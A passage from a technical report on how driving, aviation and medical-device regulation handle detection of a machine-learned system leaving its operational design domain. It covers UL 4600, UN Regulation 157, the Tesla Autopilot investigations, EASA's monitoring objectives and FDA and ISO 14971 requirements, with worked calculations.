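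Koopman proposes measuring how often vehicles leave the ODD and how well tests cover the conditions inside it. Developers can also look for failures that cluster around something the ODD doesn't mention. If cars keep miscalculating their braking on cobblestones, the cause may be a surface type missing from the ODD rather than a fault in the brakes. Groups of ten or twenty people running in formation near a military base could similarly cause errors in a system that predicts pedestrians' movements.

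The share of exits that the vehicle detects could be a crucial measurement, but it is hard to obtain, because a vehicle cannot log an exit it has missed. Koopman suggests looking for missed exits when investigating failures and incidents. This finds only the missed exits that led to trouble. Suppose a fleet logs 98 exits and investigators find 2 more behind incidents. The detection rate then looks like 98%. But if only one missed exit in 50 leads to an incident, those 2 incidents point to about 100 missed exits, and the true rate is

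$$\frac{98}{98 + 100} \approx 49\%$$

The estimate depends heavily on an unknown fraction. Alternatively, people or better sensors can check a random sample of ordinary driving, which also finds harmless missed exits but costs far more per exit found.

### What conformance with UL 4600 shows

UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* lists changes in the standard's current third edition, including a more precise definition of one preferred form of safety performance indicator, examples for lorries, and requirements for what happens after an incident.

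An independent assessor checks the safety case, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, explains that the assessor may work for the developer. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and mandates no technology. Conformance therefore shows that a developer has made a complete and traceable argument about exits, by the standard's criteria. One conforming vehicle may still detect a snowstorm that another misses, and the public may be unable to compare the two.

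The scope of UL 4600 also ends at the point where a human takes control. In one of its examples, a vehicle is designed to give a qualified driver ten seconds' warning before handing over. UL 4600 covers whether the vehicle gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough. UN Regulation 157 sets ten seconds as the minimum.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

Two newer ISO documents fill gaps between these standards and engineering work. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI elements in road vehicles, including data requirements and post-deployment measures. It connects errors in learned components with the vehicle-level hazards that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 address. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents ISO/TS 5083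 and UL 4600 as complementary frameworks for vehicles at levels 3 to 5, for which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone are insufficient. As a PAS and a TS, the two ISO documents have a lower status than full international standards.

### Regulation 157: what the car must recognise

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. The driver may do something else but must remain available. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original text limited the system to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

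Unlike ISO 21448, the regulation requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it has to hand control back to the driver. The system may switch on only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather and infrastructure must also allow operation, the driver must be belted and available, and the system must have passed its self-check. If one of these conditions lapses during the journey, the system generally has to immediately ask the driver to take over.

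The duty covers "all situations", which is more than an authority can check. The manufacturer declares the types of situation in which the car will ask the driver to take over, and the assessors examine that declaration. The regulation defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance "but assumed as very likely in happening", such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The duty still applies to situations that nobody declared, but the car may have no detector for them, and their detection may not have been tested.

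Some conditions move the boundary gradually. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognise a target. The permitted top speed depends on that distance, which must be at least 150 m for 130 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h and 60 m for 80 km/h. The system must also adapt its speed to its actual range. If fog cuts the range from 150 to 90 m, slowing to about 100 km/h may be enough to keep the car within its limits. When slowing down is no longer enough, the system hands control back to the driver or does not switch on.

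### A planned and an unplanned exit at 130 km/h

The end of a motorway is a planned event, because the route shows it in advance. When a car approaches it at 130 km/h, the system issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for the request that the driver take over. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends whatever the driver was doing on the car's screens. Within 4 seconds the warning must escalate and include a vibration or similar physical signal. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system confirms that the driver is attentive, the system switches off.

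If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It may do so no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand. At 130 km/h the car travels 36.1 m each second, so in that time it covers

$$36.1\ \text{m/s} \times 10\ \text{s} = 361\ \text{m}$$

It then slows with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes another 9 seconds and

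$$\frac{(36.1\ \text{m/s})^2}{2 \times 4\ \text{m/s}^2} \approx 163\ \text{m}$$

The demand therefore has to start at least 524 m before the end of the motorway if the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins. For planned events, the regulation requires the demand to start early enough that the car stops before reaching the event if the driver does not respond.

The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event. If roadworks have removed the lane markings and the car detects this 150 m ahead, the minimum sensor range at this speed, it reaches the unmarked stretch 4.2 seconds later. The ten-second wait still applies, because the regulation permits an immediate stopping manoeuvre only after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, and missing lane markings are not such a failure.

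| | Planned exit: end of the motorway | Unplanned exit: lane markings missing 150 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised through | Route known in advance | Sensors during the journey |
| Demand starts | At least 524 m before the exit | On detection, 150 m before the exit |
| Latest escalation | After 4 s and 144 m | After 4 s and 144 m |
| Earliest stopping manoeuvre | After 10 s and 361 m | After 10 s and 361 m |
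| Standstill | After 19 s and 524 m | After 19 s and 524 m |
| Final position | At or before the exit | About 374 m beyond the exit |

These distances assume a constant speed during the ten seconds and a driver who never responds. The system may slow down while it waits. Slowing evenly from 130 to 60 km/h would cut the distance covered in those ten seconds from 361 m to 264 m, but the car would still enter the unmarked stretch before the manoeuvre began. The system may stop earlier only if the situation requires it, for example if an obstacle blocks the road. It remains responsible for emergency braking throughout.

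After an unplanned exit, the car can drive for several seconds outside the conditions in which the system was allowed to switch on. The manufacturer needs evidence that the system can steer and brake safely during that time. In practice, the tested conditions have to extend some way past the point where the alarm sounds. DLR built in a similar margin for its drone by setting warning limits inside the drone's real limits. There is no such margin when an event ruins perception at once.

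The manoeuvre ends wherever the risk is lowest, such as the hard shoulder if the car can reach it, or otherwise the car's own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again without restarting the engine.

A recorder stores the date, time and software version for every minimum risk manoeuvre and every transition demand, whether a planned event, an unplanned event or something else caused the demand. These records can be used to count the exits that the car recognised, but they omit the exits it missed, which is the same gap that Koopman describes in fleet statistics.

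### Vehicles without a driver to warn

The ten-second interval makes no sense in a vehicle without a driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, including driverless shuttles on predefined routes and automated valet parking. It requires the system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, respond when a condition no longer holds, and be able to anticipate exits. When the vehicle reaches the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre itself and warn any on-board or remote operator. The duty to monitor the ODD is more explicit here than in ISO 21448, although the manufacturer still defines the ODD.

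The UN has since adopted rules for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved them on 24 June 2026 and that they were expected to enter into force about a month later. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) confirms two instruments. One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation for countries that have different certification systems and fall under a separate agreement.

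Both rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts emphasize the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring over strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN News reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

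The approach is close to that of UL 4600, except that an approval authority assesses the safety case. It suits the variety of vehicles, because a single waiting time or sensor range could hardly fit a robotaxi, a motorway lorry and a parking system. The disadvantage is that the quality of exit detection will depend more on how critically authorities read each safety case than it does under Regulation 157, where anyone can time whether the car waited ten seconds.

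### The dispute over driver assistance

At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to whatever happens. US regulators have argued with Tesla for years about whether such a system should enforce its operating limits.

The dispute began in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system engaged hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Tesla's manual described the steering function as intended for limited-access highways, where no traffic crosses, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they are designed for.

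In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a highway with cross traffic, killing its driver. Tesla told the NTSB during the investigation that ODD limits do not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use Autopilot contributed to the crash. It had already repeated its 2017 request in its report on a fatal March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver of a Model X had been playing a game on a phone. That crash supports the request less strongly, because it happened on a freeway, the kind of road for which Tesla intended the system.

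Tesla's position has some logic, because a level 2 driver is always the fallback and can often judge rain or a confusing junction better than the car can. If the driver is watching, leaving the ODD changes little, since the driver should already be ready to brake. United Nations rules for driver assistance also leave responsibility with the driver, although they describe the assistance as working within "system boundaries".

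But the argument depends on the driver paying attention, and in both Florida crashes the NTSB found that the drivers had relied too much on Autopilot and were not paying attention. The argument also conflicts with ISO 21448, whose table of automation levels gives level 2 a limited ODD. The standard treats activation outside the ODD as misuse, which the developer has to analyse if it is reasonably foreseeable, even though the driver is responsible for it.

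The limit at issue in Florida was also one of the easier ones to enforce. A satellite position and a map will usually show whether a road has cross traffic, whereas a car can't readily measure whether rain is too heavy for its camera. Regulation 157 already sets a similar limit on the roads where a level 3 system can be switched on.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and more checks on drivers who used the steering function outside controlled-access highways. The update did not confine the function to those highways, although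 the National Transportation Safety Board had asked for that restriction. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

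## Aviation: EASA's monitoring objectives and the industry standard

UN Regulation 157 fixes the time between a car's alarm and its stopping manoeuvre. EASA has worked mostly on an earlier step, detecting that a machine-learned component has left its ODD and making this known to a crew or developer. Issue 02 of the concept paper is its most developed text on this and sets numbered objectives for companies applying for approval. EASA reasons that the evidence for a trained model supports a given level of performance within a defined ODD, so someone has to check in service that the inputs are still inside the ODD and that the performance is still at that level.

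Issue 02 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that takes some decisions or actions itself under human oversight (Level 2). It leaves out Level 3, where people oversee the system from a distance or not at all. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and any model that keeps learning after approval.

The restriction to frozen models makes monitoring simpler. A frozen model running on sound hardware processes the same input the same way throughout its service life, so if it does worse in service than in tests, the likely cause is a change in the inputs. A model that kept learning could start to perform differently than it did in tests even if the inputs stayed the same, and checking the inputs would not detect that.

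### From confidence to records

EASA's monitoring objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09) apply to the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the part of a system that contains the learned model and the software around it.

| Objective | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Measurements, or an estimate of uncertainty | An indication of confidence in the constituent's output |
| EXP-05 | The system's inputs, and the ranges and distributions in the ODD | Whether the inputs are inside the ODD |
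| EXP-06 | The outputs, and the specified limits on performance | Whether the outputs are within those limits |
| EXP-07 | The confidence from EXP-04, and a required level | Whether confidence is high enough |
| EXP-08 | The results of EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07 | Entries in the list of data to record |
| EXP-09 | Inputs, outputs and interactions with the user | Records that people can retrieve and analyse afterwards |

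"EXP" stands for explainability. All six objectives are about producing information, and none requires the system to switch itself off, hand over control or break off a landing. Developers have to work out such responses in each system's safety assessment.

EXP-06 is harder to meet than it looks, because performance means closeness to the right answer, and in flight the aircraft's true position is not available to the camera-based landing aid. One option is to compare the aid's position estimate with a satellite receiver's. Another is a plausibility check. At 100 knots an aircraft covers 8.6 m between two images taken a sixth of a second apart, so a reported jump of 100 m must be wrong. But an error that grows by half a metre per image would pass the same check and reach 30 m after ten seconds.

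EXP-07 relies on the confidence figure from EXP-04 being accurate. If a network assigns high confidence to a wrong output for an unfamiliar image, no alarm follows. In its "anticipated means of compliance" for EXP-07, a term for a method it expects to accept, EASA notes that outputs may not always be reliable and that the system should therefore compute a level of confidence, which EXP-04 already requires. The text doesn't explain how an applicant could show that the confidence is justified.

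The guidance on recording is much more detailed. Recording should start automatically, no later than the AI-based system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. The data should show the nature, time and size of each deviation from expected behaviour, and the sequence of inputs and outputs during it and, if possible, before it. EASA has three groups of users in mind:

- **The operator**, such as an airline, uses the records in its own safety management.
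- **The developer** looks for unexpected behaviour and for drift across many flights.
- **Accident investigators** reconstruct what happened, for which an airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash.

Continuous recording could fill a gap left by the recorder in Regulation 157, which logs only the exits that the car recognised. If an aircraft stores its inputs throughout, engineers can search them later for exits that the monitor missed. How well this works depends on what the aircraft stores. Flying from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway at 100 knots takes 61 seconds, during which the landing aid takes about 367 images. At 5 MB each, an assumed figure, that is 1.8 GB per approach. A developer could avoid storing nearly all of that by keeping only the brightness and contrast of each image. Engineers could use those two numbers to investigate a dark image, but could not tell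 from them that the system had mistaken a river for a runway.

### The landing aid in fog, over a river and at a flying school

Three situations show how differently the objectives work out for EASA's landing aid. The limits and error rates in them are invented.

In the first, fog cuts visibility to 3 km during an approach, below the 4 km limit. EXP-05 covers only the system's inputs, so the designers use image contrast as a proxy for visibility, with a lower limit of 0.25. If contrast falls to 0.20, the input monitor raises an alarm. If the uncertainty in the aircraft's estimated sideways position has also widened from ±3 m to ±12 m, beyond its ±10 m limit, the confidence monitor raises one too. The output monitor raises no alarm, because the positions still follow a smooth path. But if the fog leaves contrast at 0.27, the aid has left its operating domain without an input alarm, and the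 pilot's own view of the fog is the main protection.

The river that the aid briefly tracked in Florida would pass every range check under EXP-05. A comparison with a runway database could catch it under EXP-06. The confidence monitor might too, depending on how the network's uncertainty estimate behaves for rivers. EASA covers this kind of input in a separate objective, DA-02, under which the applicant must write requirements for detecting out-of-distribution inputs as well as for monitoring the ODD. An applicant who only compared measured values with their limits would therefore not have done everything Issue 02 requires.

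In the third situation, a flying school lands mostly in the evening, when the sun is low, although the tests included few such approaches. Every landing is within the limits, so only a monitor that compares many landings with the expected distribution could detect the change.

### What the pilot learns

In the human-factors part of Issue 02, objective EXP-18 requires the crew's training and instructions to include procedures for handling the possible outputs of the ODD and confidence monitors. EXP-19 requires that the user receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation.

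Objective EXP-18 covers every possible result from the monitors, while EXP-19 covers only *unsafe* conditions. An exit is not always unsafe, as the Florida flights after sunset showed, so an applicant has to decide which exits deserve a warning in the cockpit and which need only a log entry. If the system warns too rarely, the pilot may follow guidance that no test supports. Warning at every exit is also risky, since users who find a system unreliable may turn it off, as EASA notes.

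The time available limits what a warning can contain. A pilot half a nautical mile from the runway at 100 knots has 18 seconds before reaching it. EASA advises concise explanations when time is short, and accepts that a real-time explanation may have no benefit in a time-critical situation. For the landing aid, a message such as "guidance unreliable" would probably be enough in flight. The pilot can learn the reason, for example that contrast was below 0.25 for the last 12 images, in the debriefing.

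Issue 02 also sets objectives for the system to diagnose a failure, tell the user about it and propose a solution. Relying on these to catch domain exits would be unwise, because an aircraft can leave its operating domain, for example by flying into fog, without anything on board having failed.

### How the objectives scale with criticality

EASA adjusts its objectives according to a system's AI level and its assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. For equipment on aircraft, the development assurance level (DAL) runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where its effects would be minor. Ground systems for air traffic management have similar scales, called AL and SWAL. Depending on the assurance level, an applicant must satisfy an objective with an independent check, must satisfy it without one, or may leave it out.

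The AI level and the assurance level are largely separate. A display that only highlights other aircraft in a camera image has the lowest AI level, 1A, but could be safety-critical. EASA expects the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording to depend mainly on criticality. The objectives on explanations to the user also depend on the AI level, and EASA considers existing cockpit design rules sufficient for these explanations at level 1A.

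EASA appears to expect EXP-04 to EXP-08, and the warning under EXP-19, only at the three highest of its five assurance levels. It appears to expect recording under EXP-09 and procedures under EXP-18 at all five. A system at DAL D would then need records but no monitor, and its manual would need procedures for monitor results only if the developer chose to build a monitor.

At first, EASA will also not accept any learned constituent that contains items at the highest assurance levels: DAL A or B, AL 1, 2 or 3, or SWAL 1 or 2. This rules out systems such as the hypothetical runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues designed for DAL A. EASA set this limit because it has little experience with the guidance and because several demanding objectives at those levels lack means of compliance.

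DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 are all in the third-highest group, but only DAL C is open to applicants. If EXP-05 does apply only to the top three groups, DAL C equipment is currently the only kind that EASA would both accept and expect to monitor its own ODD. EASA could then approve an AL 4 learned tool for air traffic controllers without any input monitor. That is defensible if a failure at AL 4 does little harm, but it also means that the first years of approvals will produce less operating experience with such monitors than the number of approved systems might suggest.

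EASA asks for an additional layer of protection where the objectives on learning and explainability do not reduce the risk enough. For the landing aid, this could be a conventional program that compares the camera-based position with a satellite position and blanks the display if they differ by more than a set distance. This check does not require a model of what a normal image looks like, but it would be unavailable without a satellite signal, which is when a pilot most wants a camera-based aid.

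### Monitoring a distribution without an accepted method

Under EXP-05, a system should monitor its inputs "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking a range is ordinary engineering, but Issue 02 contains no anticipated means of compliance for monitoring the distribution, so an applicant doesn't know what EASA would accept as proof.

The flying school shows what a method would have to achieve. Suppose the aid misplaces the runway in 1% of images when the sun is high and in 3% when it is low. If a share $p$ of images comes from low-sun landings, the average error rate is

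$$E(p) = 0.03\,p + 0.01\,(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.02\,p$$

In the tests $p$ was 20%, so the rate was 1.4%. At the school $p$ is 60% and the rate is 2.2%. If the approved maximum is 2%, the school has exceeded it, even though every landing was within the permitted range. Solving $E(p) = 0.02$ gives $p = 0.5$, so the monitor should raise an alarm once more than half of the images come from low-sun landings.

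A limit obtained in this way is justified by how much the change harms performance, whereas a limit on statistical difference alone has no such justification. If the aid worked equally well in high and low sun, a move from 20% to 60% would be a large change in the distribution but would not affect its performance. To calculate the limit, the developer needs the error rate for each condition, which requires enough test data in each. This is easy with two conditions, but with ten parameters the developer runs into the coverage problem again.

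The amount of data in service is another obstacle. One approach produces 367 images, but they all show the same runway in the same weather under nearly the same sun. As evidence about the share of low-sun landings, they count as a single observation. If the expected share is 20% and landings are independent, four low-sun landings in a row have a probability of

$$0.2^4 = 0.0016$$

or 1 in 625, which looks like strong evidence of a change. But a student who practises four landings in one evening produces this pattern with a single decision to fly late. The monitor would have to collect landings over weeks before it could tell a busy evening from a change in use.

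Pooling data from a whole fleet is faster but can hide the problem. If 100 aircraft fly equally often, and 99 have a low-sun share of 20% while one has 60%, the fleet's share is 20.4%, which is too close to 20% to raise suspicion. The developer therefore needs to analyse aircraft or operators separately, which again leaves few landings for each.

The way parameters combine can also change while each looks normal on its own. Suppose half of the test approaches had a low evening sun and half headed west, with all four combinations equally common, so that a quarter of the approaches faced the sun. Another school also flies half of its approaches in a low evening sun, but it lands towards the west whenever the sun is low and towards the east at other times. Half of its approaches still head west, but half now face the sun. A monitor that charts sun height and direction separately would show no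 change.

An alarm that evening landings have become too common this month is no use to a pilot on approach, so it should go to the developer, who can test the aid further or restrict its use. EASA expects the developer to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for this monitoring in advance, under a separate objective, SA-03. EASA (2026) also lists questions for other aviation authorities, including how developers and operators detect and manage data drift after deployment.

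The most workable reading of EXP-05 is therefore that the aircraft checks ranges during the flight and the developer checks distributions on the ground, using the aircraft's records. The wording does not clearly permit this, since the applicant should design the AI-based *system* with the ability to monitor both. An applicant could argue that a system has that ability if it supplies the necessary records, but whether EASA agrees may depend on the project.

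Researchers who work on landing systems find the ODD hard to define. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), some monitors check operational parameters such as altitude, while others check ranges and distributions in the data, and the boundaries of the two do not always coincide. The paper also notes that engineers mostly choose machine learning for tasks they can't fully specify, such as recognising a runway in any photograph, yet EASA asks them to specify the conditions under which it works. That request is still reasonable, because engineers can write down "daylight, over land, below 3,000 ft" even if they can't define what a runway looks like. But the difficulty suggests that the written ODD will always be less precise than the model's real limits.

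Even a perfect distribution monitor would not be enough for approval. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification methods, which found that runtime monitoring, mathematical proofs about a model and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some of the certification objectives, and that none was sufficient alone at every level of criticality.

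Publishing an objective before anyone knows how to meet it can be useful, because companies learn early what EASA will want and researchers can work on a defined problem. EASA has also reasonably kept the most dangerous uses off limits in the meantime. But applicants at DAL C have to negotiate what counts as meeting the objective, and two applicants with similar systems may get different answers.

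### Where an accepted method could come from

In Issue 02, EASA expected to fill in the missing means of compliance using research projects, discussions with individual applicants and industry standards. None of these has yet produced a public, generally accepted way to monitor a distribution in flight.

EASA reports that the main research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), studied how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust models are. Representativeness is relevant to detecting domain exits because a developer needs a sound reference distribution before comparing anything with it. But a method for judging a data set before approval does not establish when to raise an alarm in service. *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report by Daedalean and EASA, covers runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection more directly, using a system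 that detects other aircraft in camera images.

Individual projects can move faster. For the first applications, EASA plans to set special conditions and to settle open points in project-specific documents called certification review items. In one of these, an applicant and EASA could agree that monthly analysis on the ground is enough for a given landing aid. Other companies could not simply rely on that agreement, since it would depend on the aircraft, the operators and the consequences of an error.

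#### The proposed rules

In NPA 2025-07, EASA is responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and two of the articles that set them concern monitoring. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, which resembles EXP-09. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can monitor its operation and detect anomalies and unexpected performance, which is close to the purpose of EXP-19. Neither article mentions the distribution of inputs, so the Act supports recording data and informing people more firmly than it supports the second half of EXP-05.

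The Act also applies less directly to aircraft than to most other products. Under Article 108, the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. A manufacturer's duty will come from those rules, and their wording will determine how much monitoring is compulsory.

A flight-school training manager quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain, risk assessment and human-centred design among the proposal's main subjects. The article also reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. ODD monitoring would answer only part of this objection, because it can show a pilot that the current image is unlike the tested ones but does not explain how the network turned a familiar image into a position.

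*EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) gave the consultation period as three months, which would have ended in February 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March. On 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to separate fields of aviation.

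#### The industry standard

EASA planned for its acceptable means of compliance to refer to industry standards where possible and supplement them where necessary. ED-324/ARP6983 is the obvious candidate. Airborne software already has a standard, DO-178C, but Werner and colleagues explain that such standards are insufficient for AI because they are written for software developed from requirements, while a learned model's behaviour comes from data.

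ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft, so applicants have no final text on ODD monitoring to follow. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the end of June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases, six months after the standard is due, so applicants may have no official example of how to apply the standard for its first six months.

Fateh Kaakai is one of the committee's two chairs, so his earlier work with colleagues gives some indication of the committee's thinking. If the standard followed their take-off example, in which the surrounding software keeps unsuitable inputs away from the model, range checks would be a normal part of the component. If the committee shares their doubt that a monitor can detect a condition missing from the ODD, it will probably put more weight on carefully defining the ODD before approval than on detecting unforeseen conditions in flight. However,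 their paper is not a committee decision, and the final text may differ.

#### The position in the United States

The FAA's approach is less detailed. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses, build on existing safety processes and use industry standards. The roadmap has no counterpart to EXP-05. ARP6983 is the SAE number for the joint standard, so a delay to the standard affects American applicants as well as European ones.

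### Level 3: when no pilot is there to warn

Both EXP-18 and EXP-19 assume an end user who can act. In Proposed Issue 03, EASA extends its guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. The draft also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

EASA had already outlined the difference between levels 3A and 3B in Issue 02. At level 3A, a person can override the system when necessary but does not watch it all the time, as when a person on the ground manages several drones. At level 3B there is no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during the flight.

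The 2026 essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the two arrangements in the draft "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only after an alert from the system, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate technical system takes over the human's monitoring role.

Remote oversight makes a missed exit more serious. A pilot who sees fog through the windscreen can act even if the landing aid gives no alarm, but a supervisor who looks at a drone only after an alert won't notice the problem. False alarms also add up across aircraft. If one person supervises ten drones and each raises one false alarm an hour, the supervisor has to investigate an alarm every six minutes on average, treating each one as if it were real.

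Reinforcement learning weakens the reference that EXP-05 needs. A runway detector learns from a fixed collection of photographs, so a developer can describe how often each condition occurs in it. A program that learns to fly by trial and error in a simulator generates much of its own training data. If it discovers early that steep approaches score badly, it will avoid them and gather little data on them, even if the simulator permits them. The conditions it practised can therefore be quite different from those the developer made available. EUROCAE's committee is preparing a report on the gaps that reinforcement learning leaves in ED-324/ARP6983, and EUROCAE also expects that report in June 2027.

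Delegated oversight avoids a human supervisor's delay and fatigue, but the overseeing system must detect what the supervised one misses. Like a car's rain detector, it helps little if it shares a camera with the system it monitors. If both were trained on the same photographs, both may err on the same river. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the overseer different sensors and conventional rules, such as a fixed map of where the drone may fly. An overseer that is a learned model would need its own ODD, its own test evidence and a way to detect when it has left its domain.

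## Medical devices: intended use, input checks and monitoring after release

EASA asks designers to make a learned system check its inputs against its ODD. Neither US nor EU medical device law has a similar general rule. The manufacturer states the device's intended use, regulators largely trust clinicians to keep to it, and the manufacturer monitors the device's performance after release. Medical rules therefore seem to require little domain-exit detection from the device itself. This reading fits software that advises a doctor, but it fits less well when software makes a diagnosis alone, and it fails for a pump that doses insulin while its user sleeps.

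### Intended use and labelling

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program IDx-DR in April 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph a patient's retinas, and the program checks the images for more than mild diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes). The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specifies one camera model. The FDA also advised against using the program during pregnancy, when retinopathy can worsen quickly.

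IDx-DR does not detect pregnancy from a photograph, so someone at the clinic has to ask. If a pregnant patient isn't asked, the program returns an ordinary result and nobody notices that she is outside the program's intended use.

Crossing this boundary is also sometimes acceptable. US law restricts what a manufacturer may market a device for, but doctors may generally use it outside its labelling if they judge that this suits the patient. A device that blocked every such use would take that judgement away from them. This is a reason to leave the decision to the doctor, and it has no real equivalent in driving.

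A device can be used well outside a boundary like the American one. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes a study at a German diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021 that accepted any consenting inpatient with diabetes, including people with known eye conditions, and used two camera models. This is legitimate in a study because researchers examine the patients independently, but in an ordinary clinic nobody would be checking the program's results for such patients.

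The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is its fullest account of what labelling should contain. Under the draft, a manufacturer should list the compatible input devices and the accepted ways of acquiring an image or signal, explain what happens if an input is lost, and describe all known limitations. These include limitations too mild for a formal warning, such as training data with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. The labelling may also need to define terms. If a hospital and a manufacturer both have a data field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report, every value would pass a range check even though some would have the wrong meaning.

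Labelling works only if the right person reads it at the right time. The FDA suggests putting important information on the screen or in alerts as well as in the manual. It also warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. When disclosure isn't enough, the manufacturer needs a stronger control than labelling.

### How ISO 14971 can turn an exit into a required check

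ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer lists the hazards that can arise in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, then estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. The manufacturer sets limits on risk and has to reduce any risk that exceeds them. It should first try a safer design, then a protective measure in the device, and only then warnings or training.

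Take a retinal program that receives photographs too dark to interpret. Suppose this happens to 5% of patients, 24% of those patients have the disease, and the program wrongly calls 80% of the diseased ones healthy. (All three figures are invented.) Among 1,000 patients, the number sent home with undetected disease because of a dark photograph is

$$1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.24 \times 0.80 = 9.6$$

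A warning in the manual might help a little. A quality check that stops 95% of the dark photographs would reduce the number from 9.6 to about 0.5. If the manufacturer considers 9.6 unacceptable and can't fix the problem through the camera or the lighting, the check becomes a required part of the device, and the manufacturer must verify that it works.

Pregnancy needs a different control because no image check will detect it. The program could require staff to answer a question about pregnancy before it starts. This would make the exit harder to overlook, but the control would still depend on a truthful answer.

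The standard also requires manufacturers to consider whether a control creates new risks. For example, a quality check can reject a usable photograph and leave a patient without a result.

ISO 14971 is voluntary, but manufacturers are under a lot of pressure to follow it. The FDA recognises the standard, and the agency's draft refers manufacturers to it and to a companion document on machine learning, AAMI CR34971. US quality-system rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 also use the term "risk management" where the old rules used "risk analysis". The standard's weak point is that each manufacturer sets its own limits of acceptable risk. Two companies with similar products could disagree about whether dark photographs need an automatic check, and a regulator would have to notice the difference when reviewing their files.

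### The FDA's draft on input checks and uncertainty

The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and has not finalised it. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. Even the final version will not be binding, like other regulator guidance. Two major trade associations have argued that the draft partly repeats existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

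Under the draft, the manufacturer should describe "any quality control criteria or algorithms" that the device applies to its input data. The word "any" means that the manufacturer can decide, based on its risk analysis, whether to include such checks.

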